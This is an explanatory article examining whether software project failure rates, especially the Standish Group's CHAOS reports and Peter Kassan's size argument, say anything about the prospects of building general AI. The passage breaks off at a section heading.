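# Software project failure rates as evidence about building general AI

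## What does it mean to judge general AI by the record of software projects?

General AI, or human-level AI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work humans can. AI systems are software, so one way to guess how an attempt to build general AI will go is to look at how large software projects have gone. Many ran late, cost far more than planned or never delivered anything. Some sceptics conclude that general AI, as the largest software project of all, should go the same way. The computer scientist Peter Kassan put the chance of completing a software simulation of the human cortex at "effectively zero" in *A.I. Gone Awry*, an essay for the magazine Skeptic.

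The argument borrows its terms from project management and from the psychology of forecasting, and it is hard to judge without them.

### Projects and how they fail

*Projects and The Project Lifecycle*, from the Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional body, defines a project as a temporary endeavor to create a unique product, service or result. SEBoK's *Project (glossary)* includes a definition from an international standard, which adds that a project has defined criteria for starting and finishing, and works to specified resources and requirements. A software project is a project whose product is software. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), a standard vocabulary for engineers, describes software as computer programs and procedures, possibly with documentation and data. Writing a payroll system for a city is a software project, but keeping it running for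 the next twenty years is not.

The specified resources and requirements matter most here, because people later measure the project against them. A plan sets out what the software will do, what it will cost and when it will be ready. Three different things can then go wrong, and in everyday talk people call the project "failed" in all three cases.

One is an overrun, the amount by which the actual cost or duration exceeds the estimate. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, gives the usual convention for costs:

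overrun = (actual cost − estimated cost) ÷ estimated cost × 100%

A project with a budget of $10 million that costs $20 million has a 100% overrun. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, compares the estimate at the time of the decision to build with the actual cost at completion. Starting from a later, better-informed estimate would usually give a smaller overrun for the same project. In Flyvbjerg's sample, rail projects overran by 44.7% on average and roads by 20.4%.

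So an overrun depends on the estimate as much as on the work. Flyvbjerg blames low estimates partly on honest optimism and partly on promoters who deliberately understate costs to get their project approved over a rival's. In both cases, a project can overrun even if the builders do their work well. A project can also go far over budget and still produce something that works. The Sydney Opera House cost fifteen times its estimate, an overrun of 1,400%, and audiences have gone there ever since it opened.

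A cancelled project is one that its backers stop before it has delivered a working system. It has no final cost to put into the formula above, so an average of overruns computed that way covers only the projects that finished. Cancelling a project is sensible when the remaining work will cost more than the result is worth.

The third possibility is that the project delivers something that doesn't do what people wanted. Software can be on time, on budget and true to its specification, and still be of little use because the specification was wrong. Flyvbjerg records this separately, as a benefit shortfall. For example, Bangkok's Skytrain, a $2 billion elevated railway, drew less than half the forecast traffic, and many of its cars sat in the garage.

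The failure rate of software projects depends heavily on which outcomes count as failures. In the first of its CHAOS reports, the Standish Group (1995), a consultancy, classed 16.2% of projects as successes, 31.1% as cancelled and 52.7% as "challenged", meaning that they were completed and put to use but fell short of the plan on time, money or features. The failure rate is 31% if only cancelled projects count and 84% if challenged projects count too. Under these categories, a system delivered exactly to plan would be a success even if nobody used it. *A replicated survey of IT software project failures* (2008) instead counts cancelled projects and completed projects that performed poorly as failures. It concludes that most software projects deliver, though the failure rate is still arguably high for an applied discipline.

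The difference between overruns and cancellation matters a lot for general AI. If its builders should expect overruns, general AI will arrive later and cost more than they say. If they should expect cancellation, particular attempts will produce nothing, but others may still succeed. No amount of evidence about overruns can support a sceptic who thinks nobody will build general AI, because that claim requires something like cancellation across every attempt.

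### Lines of code and function points

Sceptics emphasise size because they think larger software projects are more likely to fail. Engineers measure software size in several ways, two of which matter here.

The simpler way to measure a program's size is to count its lines of code, the written instructions in the program. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Estimating Software Size*, this is the predominant method, largely because many organisations already have counts for their past programs. *Estimating Software Size* also warns that counts vary a lot with the programming language and the counting rules, and that no standards body controls the rules for many sizing methods. Two people can disagree about whether a comment or a blank line counts. A job that takes ten lines in one language may take a hundred in another, so the longer program looks ten times bigger even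 though it does the same job. The number of lines is also a guess until someone has written the program.

Function points are meant to avoid this problem by measuring what a program does for its users. Allan Albrecht of IBM introduced them in 1979, and IEEE's *Functional Point Analysis* sets out roughly the following procedure. The analyst draws a boundary around the program and identifies five kinds of item: inputs, outputs, inquiries, files the program maintains, and files it reads from other systems. In a library's catalogue program, the form for adding a book is an input, a monthly report totalling the fines is an output, and a title search is an inquiry. The list of books is a file the program maintains, and the list of students, if the university registry keeps it, is a file from another system. The analyst rates each item as simple, average or complex, assigns the corresponding weight,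 and adds up the weights. An optional last step scales the total for fourteen general characteristics of the system, such as performance requirements, though many practitioners now skip it.

Because function points ignore the programming language, an analyst can compare a new project with an old one written in COBOL, using the requirements alone, before any code exists. But function points count what crosses the program's boundary and what the program stores, so a very difficult calculation inside the program adds little to the total.

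In the endnotes to the Skeptic essay, Kassan puts one function point at about 125 lines of code, so a project of 10,000 function points has about 1.25 million lines. At that rate, Microsoft Windows, which Kassan put at about 40 million lines, would have about 320,000 function points. These conversions are crude because the number of lines per function point depends on the programming language.

### The outside view

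If someone did have trustworthy records of how past projects turned out, they could use a well-developed method to predict the outcome of a new one. The standard example of this method has nothing to do with software.

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to design a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some experience of sample lessons. Kahneman then asked each member to write down privately how long it would take to hand a finished draft of the textbook to the Ministry of Education. The answers clustered around two years, ranging from one and a half to two and a half.

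One member, Seymour Fox, was an expert in curriculum development, and Kahneman asked him how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished. As far as he could recall, the rest had all taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average compared with those teams. Fox's own written guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's, although he had known this history, because he had not connected it with the forecast.

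The team debated for a few minutes and carried on, though Kahneman thinks they should have quit that day. The book took eight more years, a 300% overrun on the two-year guess, and by then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm and nobody ever used it.

The two-year guess was an example of what Kahneman and a fellow psychologist, Amos Tversky, later named the inside view, a forecast based on the details of the plan. The members knew how many chapters they meant to write and how long the first two had taken, and they extrapolated. But the first chapters were easier than the rest, and no one could have listed in advance the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that would delay the work. Fox's answer to the second question was an outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases. Those cases are the reference class, and the share of them with a given outcome is that outcome's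 base rate. The base rate for never finishing was 40%.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets this out as a procedure called reference class forecasting, with three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects similar to the new one. It has to be broad enough for the statistics to mean something and narrow enough that its members really are comparable.
2. Get the distribution of outcomes in that class. This takes credible records of a sufficient number of projects.
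3. Place the new project in the distribution.

Fox did all three from memory in a few minutes. His class was teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Of those teams, 40% never finished, and the rest took seven to ten years. He placed his own team slightly below the middle.

The third step is where the particulars of the new project come back in. In statistical terms, the forecaster pulls the planners' guess toward the class average and widens the range around it. One way to write the first part is

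forecast = A + w × (G − A)

where A is the class average, G is the planners' guess, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the better such guesses have tracked real outcomes in the past. Take two years for G and, for the teams that finish at all, 8.5 years for A, the middle of Fox's range. If w is 0.5 the forecast is 5.25 years. If guesses of this kind have been worthless, w is 0 and the forecast is simply 8.5. Kahneman describes the same move from the other end: start from the average and adjust. Someone guessing the height of a woman in New York should begin with the average for women in the city, and go up a bit on learning that her son is the starting center of his school's basketball team.

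The curriculum story illustrates the outside view well but is poor evidence for it. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke and argues for the outside view on general grounds, provided that the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. The outside view also has some experimental support. Flyvbjerg reports a study in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group, whom the researchers first asked about their own and their peers' entrance scores, rated themselves 20% lower but were still overconfident. In 2004 the British government decided to use reference class forecasting when appraising large transport projects.

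Flyvbjerg expects the method to help most with projects that are new to their planners but use well-known technology, such as a city's first metro line. Choosing a reference class is harder when the technology itself is unfamiliar, and people relying on a historical record may not foresee an outcome more extreme than anything in it. General AI is unfamiliar technology, and forecasters disagree about which past cases it resembles.

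### Programs that people write and networks that they train

The record of software projects is hard to apply to general AI partly because developers build today's AI systems differently from, say, a payroll system. Programmers write the payroll system's rules themselves, such as multiplying any hours beyond forty a week by one and a half. A neural network, the kind of system behind current chatbots, is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on numbers called parameters, or weights. A large network has many billions of them. People write the training code, which specifies the chain and the procedure for adjusting the parameters, but they do not choose the parameters' values, which typically start out random. The computer runs an example through the network, such as the opening of a sentence, and compares the output with the word that actually came next. It calculates which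 small change to each parameter would have brought the output closer, makes those changes, and repeats the process with more examples. This computation, called a training run, can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months for a large network. Because the finished network's abilities depend on its parameters, nobody could tell what it can do by reading the training code.

Lines of code and function points are measures of software size that don't include parameters, so it is unclear how large a software project a trained network is, or whether the question makes sense. Kassan granted that a program to simulate the brain might be fairly simple, with all the complexity in its data, but called the distinction between program and data "unimportant".

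How much anyone can learn about general AI from the record of software projects depends on whether the failure statistics are sound and whether general AI belongs to the class of projects they describe. The statistics are sound if the people who gathered them sampled projects fairly and counted as failures the outcomes a forecaster cares about. The sceptic needs both conditions to hold. Even a perfect count of failed payroll systems would not support the sceptic's case if training a network is a different kind of undertaking.

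## Who argued that general AI is too large a software project to succeed, and how?

Kassan made the sceptic's case most fully in the Skeptic essay. Kassan, who had a long career in the software products industry, published it in 2006, a year after Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot handheld computer, announced a company that would use neuroscience to build human-level AI. Kassan spends much of the essay on objections unrelated to software size. He thinks programs that manipulate symbols fail because understanding even one sentence can take unlimited knowledge of the world, and he thinks roboticists have produced only promises in fifty years. He makes the size argument only when discussing neural networks and attempts to model the brain. It is an argument against simulating the brain, so his case against general AI as a whole also depends on his other objections.

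### The arithmetic

The cerebral cortex has about 30 billion neurons, with about a thousand trillion connections, or synapses, between them. Kassan supposes that a program to simulate it would need the equivalent of just one line of code per synapse. He compares this with Microsoft Windows, at 40 million lines probably the largest software product anyone had written:

1,000,000,000,000,000 lines ÷ 40,000,000 lines = 25,000,000

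So the program would be 25 million times as large as Windows. Kassan says that "as a software project grows in size, the probability of failure increases", and concludes that the probability of success is "effectively zero".

He also estimates how many mistakes the program would contain. The lowest rate anyone had observed, he says, was about 2.5 errors per function point. At 125 lines per function point:

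1,000 trillion lines ÷ 125 = 8 trillion function points

8 trillion function points × 2.5 = 20 trillion errors

Kassan's arithmetic is right, but the error count is weaker evidence than it seems. At the same rates, Windows would have 800,000 errors, and people use it every day. The important measure is how often an error stops the program from doing its job, which Kassan doesn't estimate.

### Four premises

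The argument needs four premises:

1. General AI needs an enormous program, with something like a line of code for every synapse in the cortex.
2. The larger a software project is, the more likely it is to fail.
3. This trend continues far beyond the largest projects on record.
4. Faster computers don't solve the problem.

A critic who says that developers train AI systems instead of writing them disputes premise 1, and one who doubts the failure statistics disputes premise 2. A critic can also accept the statistics but reject premise 3, because nobody has data on projects millions of times larger than Windows. Premise 4 is doubtful if computers can do part of the work that programmers used to do.

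### Is the program really that large?

Kassan weakens premise 1 by granting that the program might be simple, with all the complexity in the data. In that case, programmers would write one routine for updating a synapse, and the computer would apply it to a thousand trillion records. Kassan replies that the distinction between program and data is unimportant, but he gives no reason.

Kassan's argument depends almost entirely on that reply. He treats data as code by counting one line per synapse, which lets him compare the result with Windows. If synapses didn't count as code, the program might be smaller than Windows, and the failure rates of large programming projects would no longer make success look hopeless. A payroll system for a million employees holds a thousand times as much data as one for a thousand employees, but it may have roughly the same code, and few people would call it a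 project a thousand times as large.

Kassan has a point that somebody would have to collect the data. He estimates that describing one real synapse takes between tens of thousands and millions of numbers, so the cortex would need at least 10 million trillion. Measuring all that may well have been hopeless in 2006. But that obstacle is a lack of measurements, and statistics about late or cancelled software have little to do with it.

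One of Kassan's own examples, the worm *C. elegans*, also suggests that the obstacle was understanding how the worm's neurons work, not the size of the program. Scientists had studied its nervous system for about 40 years and had mapped all of its roughly 300 neurons and 7,000 synapses, but Kassan points out that nobody had made a computer model of it. At one line per synapse, that model would be 7,000 lines, or 56 function points, which one programmer could write.

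The inventor Ray Kurzweil had attacked premise 1 five years before Kassan's essay, in a reply to another sceptic, Jaron Lanier. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) noted that the human genome holds about 800 million bytes. He estimated that removing the repetition leaves only 23 million, which is less than Microsoft Word and, at 40 characters a line, equivalent to fewer than 600,000 lines of code. Yet the genome produces a brain with 100 trillion connections, and he estimated that describing those connections alone would take a million times as much information as the genome contains. He argued that the genes specify processes that start out partly random and then organise themselves as the person encounters the world. He thought software could work similarly, because neural networks and other self-organising methods can produce complicated behaviour that their designers never wrote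 down and can't predict.

In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (Freethought Blogs, 2010), the biologist PZ Myers objected that the genome only starts a process, and that later interactions keep adding information to it. Counting the transistors in an Intel chip likewise wouldn't show that the operating systems and games running on it are simple.

Myers is right that 23 million bytes is not an upper bound on the complexity of a brain. Growing a simulated brain from a genome would also require simulating the cells and chemistry that the genes work through, and that could take a great deal of code. But this doesn't support Kassan's figure of a thousand trillion lines. Premise 1 is about how much code people have to write. If most of the information in a brain comes from growth and experience, they might have to write much less than the finished brain contains.

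### Where the failure rates come from

For premise 2, Kassan relies on the software consultant Capers Jones, who says that about two in three projects of 100,000 function points fail. Jones is also his source for the 2.5 errors per function point. Kassan doesn't cite the Standish Group in his notes.

Few writers, if any, explicitly apply the CHAOS figures to general AI. The figures would give a sceptic little support without premises 2 and 3. According to the Standish Group's *Chaos Report*, the average development project at a large company cost about $2.3 million, and a 31% cancellation rate on that scale is no reason to think that every attempt at general AI must fail. The CHAOS reports matter here as evidence that software projects in general go badly, which makes the sceptic's argument sound plausible even without considering the size of the cortex.

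Kassan extrapolates from the fact that large software projects often fail to the conclusion that general AI's chance of success is "effectively zero". His simulated cortex has 8 trillion function points, which is 80 million times the largest size for which he quotes a failure rate. At that largest size, a third of projects still succeed. He doesn't say how the success rate changes beyond that size, or why it should keep falling instead of levelling off.

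### Lanier's complexity ceiling

In "The Complexity Ceiling", a 2002 book chapter that Kassan quotes in his notes, the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier wrote that software can only get as complex as human engineers can analyse and manage. Unless they found a different way of creating it, they would not write programs bigger than about 10 million lines, however fast processors became. If so, the simulated cortex is far above a hard limit. Lanier's claim could therefore replace premise 3, and the argument would not need to extrapolate how quickly the risk of failure rises.

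Kassan's own example contradicts Lanier's limit of 10 million lines. He quotes the limit in a note to the sentence where he puts Windows at 40 million. Lanier had also disowned the figure by then. It had appeared again in an interview about "phenotropic" software, his name for the alternative he had in mind. Sky Lemon (2003), in *Interview with Jaron Lanier on "Phenotropic" Development*, passed it on to programmers at the discussion site Slashdot, and many of them objected. Lanier then wrote on his website that the critics were "absolutely correct", that the number should have been higher, and that the value "isn't important to the idea". An undated post, Workbench's *Jaron Lanier tells coders to start from scratch*, gives his limit as 30 million lines, which is still below Windows. Without a number for the limit, a forecaster can't use it to judge whether a particular project is too large.

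Some of the objections on Slashdot also apply to Kassan. One programmer remarked that linking two 10-million-line programs gives a 20-million-line program. Another said that many applications already exceeded 10 million lines if you counted the operating system, database engine and graphics toolkit, but that nobody had to worry about this because other people looked after those parts. A team that writes 50,000 lines on top of 40 million existing ones has a 50,000-line project. So even if general AI did need a gigantic program, building it would not necessarily require a gigantic project.

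Lanier's reasons for expecting a ceiling are better than his estimate of it. In *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe in the Reality*, Lanier (2003) blamed brittleness, meaning that software "breaks before it bends". The parts of a program communicate through protocols, exact agreements about what each message means, and a small mismatch can bring down the whole system. This becomes the main problem in large programs, though it hardly matters in small ones. Lanier also said that the costs, delays and abandonment rates of giant projects were all "increasing precipitously", but gave no figures.

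*Phenotropic Programming?* (Lewis, 2018) recounts an example from Lanier's chapter in which one team simulates a heart and another simulates a lung. To connect the two, the teams first have to agree on a protocol, such as a message that the heart has just beaten. After that, neither team can change its ideas about how the organs interact unless the other changes its program at the same time. As more people build on the protocol, changing it becomes too much work to consider.

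Lanier did apply this argument to general AI in a newspaper interview, Bohemian's *Jaron Lanier*, where he said that the machine minds predicted by the roboticist Hans Moravec were impossible because of the limits of software. But he meant software written in the usual way, and he thought there might be an alternative, phenotropic software. In such software, the simulated lung would detect a heartbeat from the movement of fluid and tissue instead of receiving a message about it, and would get better at this with feedback. Small errors would do little harm. His working example of pattern recognition was a program that tracked faces by comparing camera images with stored descriptions of faces.

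Lewis found that only a few researchers had taken up the proposal by 2018, mostly for sensor networks or for looser connections between parts of a program. That record doesn't show that Lanier's remedy works for large software in general. But neural networks are pattern recognisers that improve with feedback, so someone who accepts Lanier's diagnosis has less reason to expect the ceiling to stop these networks than to stop a program of a thousand trillion handwritten lines.

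Kassan also quotes Lanier as saying that it is "essentially impossible" to get computers to perform complex tasks reliably. Lanier's original sentence, which Kurzweil quotes at greater length, makes a much weaker claim, because it is about software that is at once reliable, easy to modify, and free of crashes and security breaches. Kurzweil thought even this went too far, and cited the programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in critical care.

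### Would faster computers help?

Kassan expected his opponents to appeal to Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every year and a half. He answered that a personal computer should by then have been about a hundred thousand times as powerful as one from 25 years earlier, but its word processor was not a hundred thousand times better. Lanier gave a similar example in *One Half a Manifesto*, a 2000 Edge essay. Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed about an hour to index his files for searching. His new laptop was far faster but had to run overnight, partly because hard disks had grown more quickly than the connections to them. In *How much can we handle?*, Lanier (2002) complained that people could not yet write software complicated enough to take advantage of the computers they were learning to build.

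Kurzweil replied that programs respond slowly because users keep demanding more from them, and that anyone who missed the old software could go back to it. He also estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, and that teams of three or four people could do in a few months what had taken a dozen people a year or more 25 years earlier.

That is a big improvement, but not nearly enough to close Kassan's gap. A factor of 25 million is between 24 and 25 doublings, which at six years each would take almost 150 years. Kurzweil's own productivity figures therefore imply a very long wait if the program has to be as large as Kassan said, so his optimism depends on the claim that it can be small.

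Premise 4 therefore depends on the same question as premise 1. In 2006 a faster processor could run the same training procedure on a larger network with more examples, although it could not supply code that nobody knew how to write. If the complexity is in parameters that a computer sets during training, faster hardware helps with the part that seems impossible by Kassan's arithmetic.

### Kassan on chatbots

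Kassan wrote about general AI again in July 2024, in Skeptic's *Chatbots and the Pursuit of Artificial General Intelligence*, but left out the size argument. He doesn't count lines of code, make a comparison with Windows or cite failure rates. He writes that large language models, the networks behind chatbots, consist "virtually entirely of parameters". He also distinguishes ordinary programming, in which people write explicit instructions, from programs that learn what to do. In 2006 he had dismissed a very similar distinction as unimportant.

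His conclusion is as negative as before, and he calls chatbots a "blind alley leading to a dead end". He now argues that they match patterns without understanding anything, have no body and no model of the world, and are too opaque for anyone to trace why they gave a particular answer. Some of his evidence was soon out of date. ChatGPT-3 answered that people can touch their left elbow with their left hand, but he reports that ChatGPT-3.5 got this right.

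The complaint that neural networks are opaque goes back to 2006, when Kassan argued that nobody could test one properly. Testers of ordinary software compare its behaviour with a detailed specification and fix the code where the two differ, but a network has no such specification and no obvious line to fix. Kassan added that even a grid of 8 by 8 black or white squares has about 18 billion billion possible patterns, too many to try. That objection would also rule out a program that adds two 32-bit numbers, which has exactly as many possible inputs and which people rely on all the time. The difficulty of finding and fixing a fault inside a network is a more serious problem. Bach (2007), in *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It*, was similarly suspicious of the idea that AI will surpass humans and then improve itself, and joked that no tester had been involved in the plan. Opacity is a reason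 to distrust a finished system, but it gives little reason to think that nobody will finish one, since software that is hard to test can still be built and be useful.

The new article also allows an update to one of Kassan's old comparisons. In 2006 he called the cortex at least 600 billion times more complicated than any artificial network. He seems to have allowed 10,000 numbers for each of the thousand trillion synapses and divided by 17 million, his maximum for the connections in a typical network with three layers of 64 neurons. That maximum is wrong, since such a network has about 12,000 connections; 17 million is four 64s multiplied together. GPT-3, the chatbot model he describes in 2024, has 175 billion parameters, and dividing by that number instead reduces the ratio to about 57 million. If each parameter counted as a line of code, as each synapse did in 2006, GPT-3 would be a finished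 project more than 4,000 times the size of Windows.

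## What do the CHAOS reports say, and can their figures be trusted?

In 2006 the software engineer Robert Glass complained in Communications of the ACM that most papers and consultants' reports about a "software crisis" cited the same source, the Standish Group's 1994 survey. Kassan didn't rely on the survey, but it did a lot to spread the belief that software projects usually fail. *A Brief History of the Waterfall Model* (2025) calls the CHAOS reports the most influential research linking software development with failure.

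### The 1994 survey

In *Jim Johnson of the Standish Group*, a 2006 interview with Hartmann, Standish's founder and chairman explained how the survey began. Standish was holding an IBM class in Belgium for about a hundred people, and wanted to know why companies that had bought tools for developing software weren't buying the licences to run the finished programs. People in the class said their projects weren't getting done, and their stories suggested that about 40% were cancelled.

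The Standish Group surveyed IT executives at American companies and public bodies, including banks, manufacturers, retailers, insurers and federal agencies. It received 365 replies covering 8,380 applications, about 23 per respondent, and also held focus groups with 41 executives. The number of applications makes the survey look more solid than it is, because all the answers came from 365 people. Standish didn't say whether respondents checked project records or answered from memory.

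Standish classed 16.2% of the projects as successful, 52.7% as challenged and 31.1% as cancelled. Large companies had the lowest success rate, at 9%, compared with 28% at small companies. But medium-sized companies had the highest cancellation rate, at 37.1%, compared with 29.5% at large companies and 21.6% at small ones.

Standish's definitions don't cover every case. A successful project had to be on time and on budget with every feature in the original specification, while a challenged one had to be late, over budget and short of features. A project that was late but on budget fits neither definition. Standish can't have applied these definitions literally, since 7.3% of responses about challenged projects were for projects with all their features. It presumably meant "or" where it wrote "and", and it wrote "and/or" in later reports.

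Standish also estimated that American organisations would spend $81 billion on cancelled projects in 1995, about a third of the $250 billion it thought they spent each year on developing applications. So Standish seems to have assumed that a cancelled project costs about as much as a completed one, which is too pessimistic if managers stop some bad projects early.

### What does 189% mean?

The best-known number from the survey, apart from the 16% success rate, is an average cost overrun of 189%. The software researchers Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* (2006), tried to find out what it meant and found three descriptions in Standish's publications that contradict each other:

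1. Challenged projects overran their estimates by 189%.
2. Challenged and cancelled projects together overran by 189%.
3. Challenged projects cost 189% of their estimates.

For a project estimated at $10 million, the first description gives a final cost of $28.9 million, while the third gives $18.9 million, an overrun of 89%. The second raises a different problem, because Standish never explained how it calculated an overrun for a cancelled project.

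Readers were confused too. Jørgensen and Moløkken randomly sampled 50 web documents that mentioned the 189% figure. Half described it as a 189% overrun, and the other half as 189% of the estimate or as an 89% overrun.

The Standish Group published enough data to decide between 89% and 189%. Its 1994 survey breaks the cost overruns down into bands, and the middle column below adds an assumed average for each band:

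| Cost overrun | Assumed average | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 10% | 15.5% |
| 21–50% | 35.5% | 31.5% |
| 51–100% | 75.5% | 29.6% |
| 101–200% | 150.5% | 10.2% |
| 201–400% | 300.5% | 8.8% |
| Over 400% | 500% | 4.4% |

More than three quarters of the responses are at or below 100%. The assumed averages are the midpoints of the bands, except that the top band has no upper limit and 500% is a guess. They give an overall average of

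0.155 × 10 + 0.315 × 35.5 + 0.296 × 75.5 + 0.102 × 150.5 + 0.088 × 300.5 + 0.044 × 500 ≈ 99%

Jørgensen and Moløkken did a similar calculation and got an average overrun close to 89%. For the average to reach 189%, the projects in the top band would have to overrun by about 2,550%, costing more than 26 times their estimates.

The mistake probably came from confusing a project's total cost with its overrun. Beside the breakdown, Standish wrote that almost a third of the projects had overruns of 150 to 200%, but the breakdown has only 10.2% between 101% and 200%. The band that holds almost a third is 51–100%, and projects in that band cost 151 to 200% of their estimates. The figures for delays have the same problem. Standish gave an average of 222%, but its breakdown fits an average overrun of 122% much better.

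In its 2000 survey, the Standish Group described the 1994 result as 189% "over the original cost estimates" and reported that the figure had since fallen to 45%. If the 1994 overrun was actually 89%, overruns had roughly halved in six years instead of falling by three quarters.

Even 89% is high compared with other surveys. Jørgensen and Moløkken found three from 1984 to 1992, two American and one Canadian, with average overruns of 33% or 34%. All three had been through scientific review. These surveys included successful projects, which Standish left out of its average. But if Standish's successful projects are counted as having no overrun, the average for all completed projects is still about 68%, twice what the other surveys found. Part of the remaining gap may come from projects that cost less than planned, which Standish had no category for and may have counted as exactly on budget.

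The confusion affected how people judged real projects. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a project that cost about two and a half times its estimate, an overrun of 146%. A report on it concluded that this was not so bad, because the industry average was 189%.

### Who answered the survey?

Jørgensen and Moløkken found another possible reason for the high numbers in a 2003 edition of Standish's research. Standish wrote there that it had gathered the 1994 data by contacting a random sample of top IT executives and "asking them to share failure stories". If that is how the survey worked, the 31% cancellation rate is as doubtful as the overrun figures, since executives thinking of failures would report more cancelled projects.

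Glass compared this with an episode from the 1980s, when people writing about the software crisis often cited a GAO study that found a terrible failure rate. Then one researcher reread it and noticed that the GAO had openly described it as a study of projects already known to be failing, and people soon stopped citing it. Glass was more careful about the Standish survey, writing that nobody outside the company knew how many responses came from that request for failure stories.

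Hartmann asked Johnson whether Standish looked for companies with a lot of failures, and he denied it. He said that Standish used big failures as case studies but did not ask for failed projects in its surveys. He described the 1994 study as a mass mailing that was "perhaps somewhat random because of the low response level". But a low response rate makes a sample less random, because the people who reply may differ from those who don't. For example, executives whose projects failed badly may be more willing to fill in a form. Johnson's denial also conflicts with Standish's own description of the survey, and he didn't explain the difference.

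Johnson had a better answer to the suspicion that Standish only heard from its own customers. Standish kept the survey separate from its consulting and paid people to take part, so that it would not depend on volunteers who wanted to influence the results. By 2006 it was recruiting from a panel of about 3,000 members. Johnson doubted that people joined because their projects were in trouble, and thought they might join to see the data, which was available only to members.

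Checking this would require the method and the data. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked Standish how it selected projects, it replied that telling them would be like giving away its business for free. It did not answer their question about how to interpret the overruns. Glass reported that other researchers had also been refused. Johnson told Hartmann that the method had "always been public", but that Standish wouldn't let anyone see the real data because companies supplied it in confidence. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold company names, but it doesn't explain why Standish couldn't publish its questionnaire, its response rate or its definition of an overrun.

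Johnson also described steps that involve a lot of judgment. Staff telephoned respondents about entries that looked wrong, and excluded some of them. To classify a project, they asked how "a reasonable person" would categorise it. These steps may be sensible for messy data, but another team could follow them honestly and get different percentages.

Johnson said that the sample was representative of application development and that it included only government and commercial organisations, with "no vendors, suppliers or consultants". Microsoft, for example, was not in it. The survey therefore covers organisations that commission software for their own use, such as banks and government departments, but not companies whose business is making software. The companies now trying to build general AI sell the systems they make, so they are the kind of company the survey excluded.

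Glass also argued that the CHAOS figures contradict everyday experience, because the computing era would be impossible without many successful software projects. He is right that computing depends on many successes, but the figures are consistent with that. Standish put the number of American projects at about 175,000 a year, and if organisations cancelled 31% of them, about 120,000 would still go into use. The prevalence of working software is evidence against a more extreme reading of the CHAOS reports, that software projects hardly ever deliver.

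### The later editions

Standish has repeated the survey many times. Its 1996 results were so odd that it held them back while it investigated. According to InfoQ, a news site for software developers, failures had risen from 31% to 40% in two years, while the average cost overrun had fallen from 189% to 142%. By 1998 the overrun was down to 69%. The Standish Group (1999) also reported that, since 1994, the share of projects finishing less than 20% late had risen from 13.9% to 41.1%, and successes from 16% to 26%.

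Jørgensen and Moløkken doubted that companies could have improved so quickly, and suggested that Standish's samples had become less biased towards failure. Later figures support them. Standish reported an average overrun of 43% for 2002, which falls to about 26% for all completed projects if its successful projects are counted as having no overrun. That is close to what the other surveys had found before 1994. If overruns were about 30% both before and after 1994, Standish's result for that year probably reflects a flawed survey rather than an unusually bad year for software.

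The table below shows the main results from 2002 onwards, with 1994 for comparison. The figures up to 2015 come from three Standish Group reports: *CHAOS Manifesto* (2011) for the years up to 2010, *The CHAOS Manifesto* (2013) for 2012, and *CHAOS Report 2015* (2015) for both 2015 rows. Varajão and Trigo quote the 2020 figures from that year's report in *Assessing IT Project Success*.

| Year | Successful | Challenged | Failed |
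|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16% | 53% | 31% |
| 2002 | 34% | 51% | 15% |
| 2004 | 29% | 53% | 18% |
| 2006 | 35% | 46% | 19% |
| 2008 | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| 2010 | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| 2012 | 39% | 43% | 18% |
| 2015, old definition | 36% | 45% | 19% |
| 2015, new definition | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| 2020 | 31% | 50% | 19% |

After 2002 the failure rate moved between 15% and 24% without a clear trend. The category also widened. In 1994 it contained only cancelled projects, but by the 2010 survey it included systems that were delivered but never used. The 2010 failure rate of 21% is therefore only an upper limit on the cancellation rate, which Standish didn't report separately.

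In 2015 Standish changed its definition of success. A successful project still had to be on time and on budget, but it now had to satisfy its customers and users rather than deliver the specified features. Jennifer Lynch of Standish explained in InfoQ's *Standish Group 2015 Chaos Report* that many projects had met all three of the old conditions but had returned no value or left their users unhappy. Standish added that customers were often happier with far fewer features than they had asked for, and that people never use most features.

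These are good reasons, and the new definition is closer to what most people mean by success. It also lowered the success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points for every year from 2011 to 2015. The projects that no longer counted as successful were all moved to the challenged category, so the failure rate stayed the same. The change in definition can account for the whole drop in the success rate from 37% for 2010 to 31% for 2020, so the drop doesn't show that software projects got worse.

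Even the "old" definition of success in the 2015 report is looser than the one from 1994. It requires a project to finish in a "reasonable" time with a "good number" of the planned features, whereas the original required all of them. This makes it hard to know how much of the rise in the success rate from 16% to 36% was real.

Standish's newest CHAOS report seems to be *CHAOS 2020: Beyond Infinity*, which Dominguez's guide to IT project management names as the latest. *Comparative research on IT project failure rates* (Arcidiacono, 2026) cites a CHAOS report from 2024, but the percentages are identical to those for 2020. The paper compares them with a success rate of about 29% for 2015–2017 and concludes that success has stagnated. It describes both success rates as the share of projects completed on time, on budget and within scope, but 29% is Standish's 2015 result under a definition that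 no longer included scope.

By 2020 Standish was advising companies to replace projects with "Infinite Flow", a continuous stream of small changes. Johnson and Mulder (2020) wrote in *Endless Modernization* that this was the only sure way to avoid challenged and failed projects. They admitted that they couldn't measure Infinite Flow, since it isn't a project, and used small modernisation projects as a stand-in. Standish sells advice on how to avoid failure, so it has a commercial interest in reporting high failure rates. This doesn't prove bias, but it makes its secrecy about its methods harder to excuse.

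### A test that only counts one kind of error

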